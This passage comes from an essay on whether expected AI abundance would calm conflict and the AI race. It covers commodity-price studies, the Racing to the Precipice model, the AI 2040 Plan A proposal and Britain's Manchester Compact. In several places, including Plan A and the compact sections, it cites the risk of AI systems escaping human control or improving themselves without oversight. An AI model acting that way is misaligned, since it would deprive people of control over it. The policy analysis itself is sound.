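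A similar pattern appears in other countries. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) pooled 46 natural experiments and found that a rise in commodity prices has no effect on conflict on average, but that higher prices for farm goods reduce conflict and higher prices for oil increase it. This is the best available evidence on whether prosperity calms people, and it shows that the effect depends on the source of the prosperity.

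### Would AI wealth be more like coffee or oil?

Some wealth is produced by workers who could stop. A militia that captures a coffee farm still needs people to pick the beans, and they can run away. Other wealth can be seized because it keeps earning money for whoever controls it, and oil is the standard example.

Wealth from AI looks more like oil. Data centres, power stations and robot factories need few workers, so whoever seized them could keep them running even if most of the local workforce fled. Unclaimed sunlight and asteroids are even easier to seize, because they don't have to be taken from anyone.

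Unlike a pipeline, though, a chip could be designed to stop working unless its owner renews a code every week. The owner could also erase its AI models before an invader arrived, or train them not to work for anyone else. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes suppliers in many countries, who might refuse to deal with a conqueror. AI wealth could therefore become quite hard to seize if its owners designed it that way. However, a thief could still gain a model's abilities by copying it, without invading anyone.

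Such designs can have a large effect. Suppose two equally rich powers have already been through the boom, and a failed attacker would keep a tenth of what it has, as in the earlier examples. The table shows how likely an attacker must be to win for an attack to be worthwhile when the victor can use only part of the loser's wealth.

| Part of the loser's wealth a victor can use | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
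|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 77% |
| Half | 64% | 85% |
| A fifth | 82% | 93% |
| A tenth | 90% | 96% |

A power with linear values that could use only a fifth of its rival's wealth would need better odds of winning before it attacked than a much more easily satisfied power that could use all of it. Making wealth useless to anyone who seizes it may therefore do more for peace than making everyone richer, which would leave the required odds unchanged. The first approach works even on powers that always want more, but it does not protect resources that nobody owns yet.

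All this evidence comes from economic changes far smaller than a thousandfold expansion. Income per person in Miguel and colleagues' sample shrank by about half a percent in the average year. World income per person a little more than doubled over the four decades that Gartzke studied, and the price of oil rose to 2.4 times its earlier level in the Colombian boom. The Colombian fighters were also mostly poor people choosing between a farm wage and a militia's, and a government with nuclear weapons faces a different choice. The studies are a fair guide to which kinds of wealth people fight over, but they tell us little about what a thousand times as much wealth would do.

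### Expecting plenty and racing anyway

The people building AI expect growth on that scale, or say they do. If expecting abundance were enough to make rivals hold back, these developers should already be holding back.

Hassabis, whose forecasts of "radical abundance" gave the argument its popular form, told Fortune in February 2026 that Google had to put its own search business at risk because "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). In May, he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on AI that speeds up its own development, and that this would bring risks as well as faster research. He was also discussing safety measures with the heads of rival laboratories.

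Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Five months earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. In September, Altman proposed a factory that could add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week. Mark Zuckerberg said that month that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence would be a bigger risk.

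Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has combined the two ideas most openly. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that AI could fit a century of medical progress into five to ten years. It also proposes that democracies secure a lead in AI, deny adversaries the best chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. In this plan, the winner offers abundance to persuade the others to stop competing. In January 2025 he argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China, hoping that a temporary American lead would become a lasting one.

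Governments talk in much the same way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises an industrial revolution and a renaissance, and describes the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety at the Paris summit, although it contained no enforceable commitments, as Axios reported. By the G20 summit in November, the American government had rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to Deccan Herald.

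China has been friendlier to international bodies. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become limited to a few countries and companies. But Xi Jinping had called for self-reliance in AI in April, and in August the government set a target of putting AI agents and devices into 90% of key areas of the economy and society by 2030.

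A dispute over chip sales that summer shows how suspicion can outweigh a shared gain. The United States blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, and then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies in China from buying the chip. Buying it would have given China more computing power but also made it more dependent on a rival.

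In September 2026 the two governments publicly shared some optimism about AI. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 document, says that AI promises to raise productivity and speed up economic growth. In the same week, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), every member, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed to be cautious about creating new regulatory systems for AI. Drexler hoped that governments would hold back once they knew their rivals also foresaw great gains. The G20 members declared some of that hope together, but the restraint they agreed on applied to regulation. In Drexler's defense, the compact describes busier factories and healthier small businesses, which are far smaller gains than a thousandfold expansion.

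### Why they compete

The AI race is only a partial test of the argument. Building a better AI model is not an attack, and the United States and China have not bombed each other's data centres. This could be the restraint the argument predicts, but nuclear weapons would explain it equally well. The argument also requires that rivals can count on a large share of the abundance, and none can yet. The race is still evidence against the simpler belief that expecting abundance is enough to make rivals hold back.

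Many governments may keep competing because they don't believe AI will bring abundance. Hassabis complained to Axios in May 2026 that his economist friends were still not taking the technology seriously enough. But disbelief doesn't explain the companies' behavior well. The executives who predict the most abundance are also spending the most, and people who expected only ordinary growth would have less reason to hurry.

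Commercial pressure matters. A company that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors within months, long before any share of a transformed economy could make up for the losses. It resembles the power that looked only one year ahead in the earlier calculations. But commercial pressure alone can't explain why governments compete, or why China's officials would steer their companies away from useful chips.

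The role of status is harder to judge because nothing in the public record separates it well from the desire for safety. The phrase "global dominance" sounds like a wish for rank, but a government that wanted only safety might also use it, since being far ahead is one way to be safe.

Fear of what a rival would do with the technology is the most clearly documented motive. In a 2017 email that a lawsuit later made public, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Elon Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is AI that can do nearly anything a person can). OpenAI, one of the main competitors, thus set out partly to keep control away from Hassabis, who now speaks of radical abundance. Amodei's case for export controls rests on a similar fear about China.

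Fear seems to drive most of what the governments do, and fear and commercial pressure together seem to drive most of what the companies do. If so, promises of abundance would calm the race only alongside some assurance about who would be in control.

### A model of racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

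A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it minds that rival winning. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the team behind has to choose a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The team behind therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ ÷ e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's AI is only 10% likely to be safe. If enmity is 0.2, the figure is 50%, and at 0.1 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

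If instead no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level equal to the smaller of μ ÷ (n·e) and 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 5% |

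Knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% if nobody knows the teams' capabilities and 83% if everybody does.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argues that sharing source code and scientific ideas could narrow the gap between competitors until the leader can't use any safety method that causes delay without losing the race. He is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a project's goals.

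In this model, abundance could make the race safer by lowering enmity (e). If teams expected to live almost as well after a rival's victory as after their own, e would be close to zero and the race would be fairly safe, even though every team would still be racing. But abundance lowers enmity only if the winner can be trusted to share it. Otherwise, a rival's victory would be about as bad as before.

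The teams in this model have to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman ask whether states should. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack first. Haste would make the builders more likely to lose control of the system. And a government or company that won could use its power against democracy at home.

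A state that takes these dangers seriously should prefer no race to winning one. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Whether they are right depends on how large the dangers are. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, winning the race is worth 12, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If racing alone carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 10.8 on average, and the state will race however much it trusts its rival. At a 20% risk, racing alone is worth only 9.6, so the state prefers mutual restraint, and the obstacle is whether it can trust its rival to hold back too. Two governments that agree on everything else could still differ on whether racing is better than mutual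 restraint, because one thinks its engineers can keep control.

Katzke and Futerman's argument resembles the argument from abundance, since by both a power should prefer restraint to trying for everything. But their reason is that victory might ruin the power, which could be true even of one that would never be satisfied with any share.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for restraint so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells the story of a deal that the group thinks the United States and China should make. The group writes in its announcement, *AI 2040*, that in the story the two governments delay superintelligence to 2040, and that it would have arrived in 2030 without their decisive action. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's central request, a "verified slowdown"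 agreed by the major powers.

Kokotajlo explained how the deal would work in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours. AI companies would stop short of letting AI rapidly improve itself. They would publish how they train their models and open their research to inspection, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built under it would be destroyed.

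Each country would regulate its own companies, and the countries would check on one another. The plan is therefore close to voluntary multipolar restraint, applied to AI research instead of the stars. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime the linchpin.

Verification looks feasible on the project's figures. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new one. A secret project running on smuggled chips would fall behind those run openly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe uses. Their agreement also relies on verification, because the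 parties don't trust each other.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may neglect safety to overtake. This seems to conflict with Plan A's openness, but Plan A also limits how fast anyone may go, and inspectors would be looking for attempts to overtake this way.

The plan's most interesting feature for the argument from abundance is that the new data centres would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo's reason is that the world's computing power would keep growing during a pause, so a race that resumed after some years would start with ten or even a hundred times as much and go even faster. The rule would also make much of the new wealth depend on peace. A country that broke the agreement would lose part of what it had gained and could not seize its rival's new data centres. But the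 destruction might never happen, since a government on the brink of a new race would badly want to keep its machines.

Plan A would allow great abundance, but the motive for its "slowdown" is fear. The countries cap economic growth at one doubling a year, which is fast enough for Drexler's whole thousandfold expansion in ten years, so a country that agreed to the plan would give up very little comfort. Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants to benefit from the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks. But his reasons for stopping are that AI systems could escape human control and that a few people could gain enormous power.

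Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project throughout, but their staffs coordinated constantly because they faced a common danger. He also thinks AI gives a leading power more reason to restrain itself than nuclear weapons did, because a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner or make a president into a dictator.

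The plan might leave one cause of violence in place. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans in the story have jobs, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. If miners and coffee pickers stay out of militias partly because they would lose their wages, people who get an income without working would have less to lose by joining one. But they would be far richer than workers in Colombia's coffee regions, and a government could stop paying those who took up arms. No study has observed people living on a dividend like this.

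The project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would also partly slow China, which makes acting first less risky than it looks. As of early December 2026, the two governments have made no such deal.

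### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is much milder. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands.

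Burnham mentions healthcare, jobs and growth as benefits of AI, but the case for agreement is based on the dangers of AI, particularly AI that could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The proposal doesn't depend on countries being content with what they will have, or specify how they should divide the gains.

The guardrails are much less demanding than Plan A. They set no limit on computing power or the speed of research, and a country could accept all four while trying to win the race. They might still increase trust, because through shared incident reports and outside checks each government would learn more about what the others are building. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

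Burnham will need the agreement of governments that promised in September to be wary of new AI regulators. The United States will probably be the hardest to persuade, since a compact with independent checks could look like the international control it has already rejected. Britain itself refused to sign a non-binding statement in Paris in February 2025, but less than two years later it is asking others to sign something firmer. Burnham says Britain changed its position because AI seemed closer to escaping human direction.
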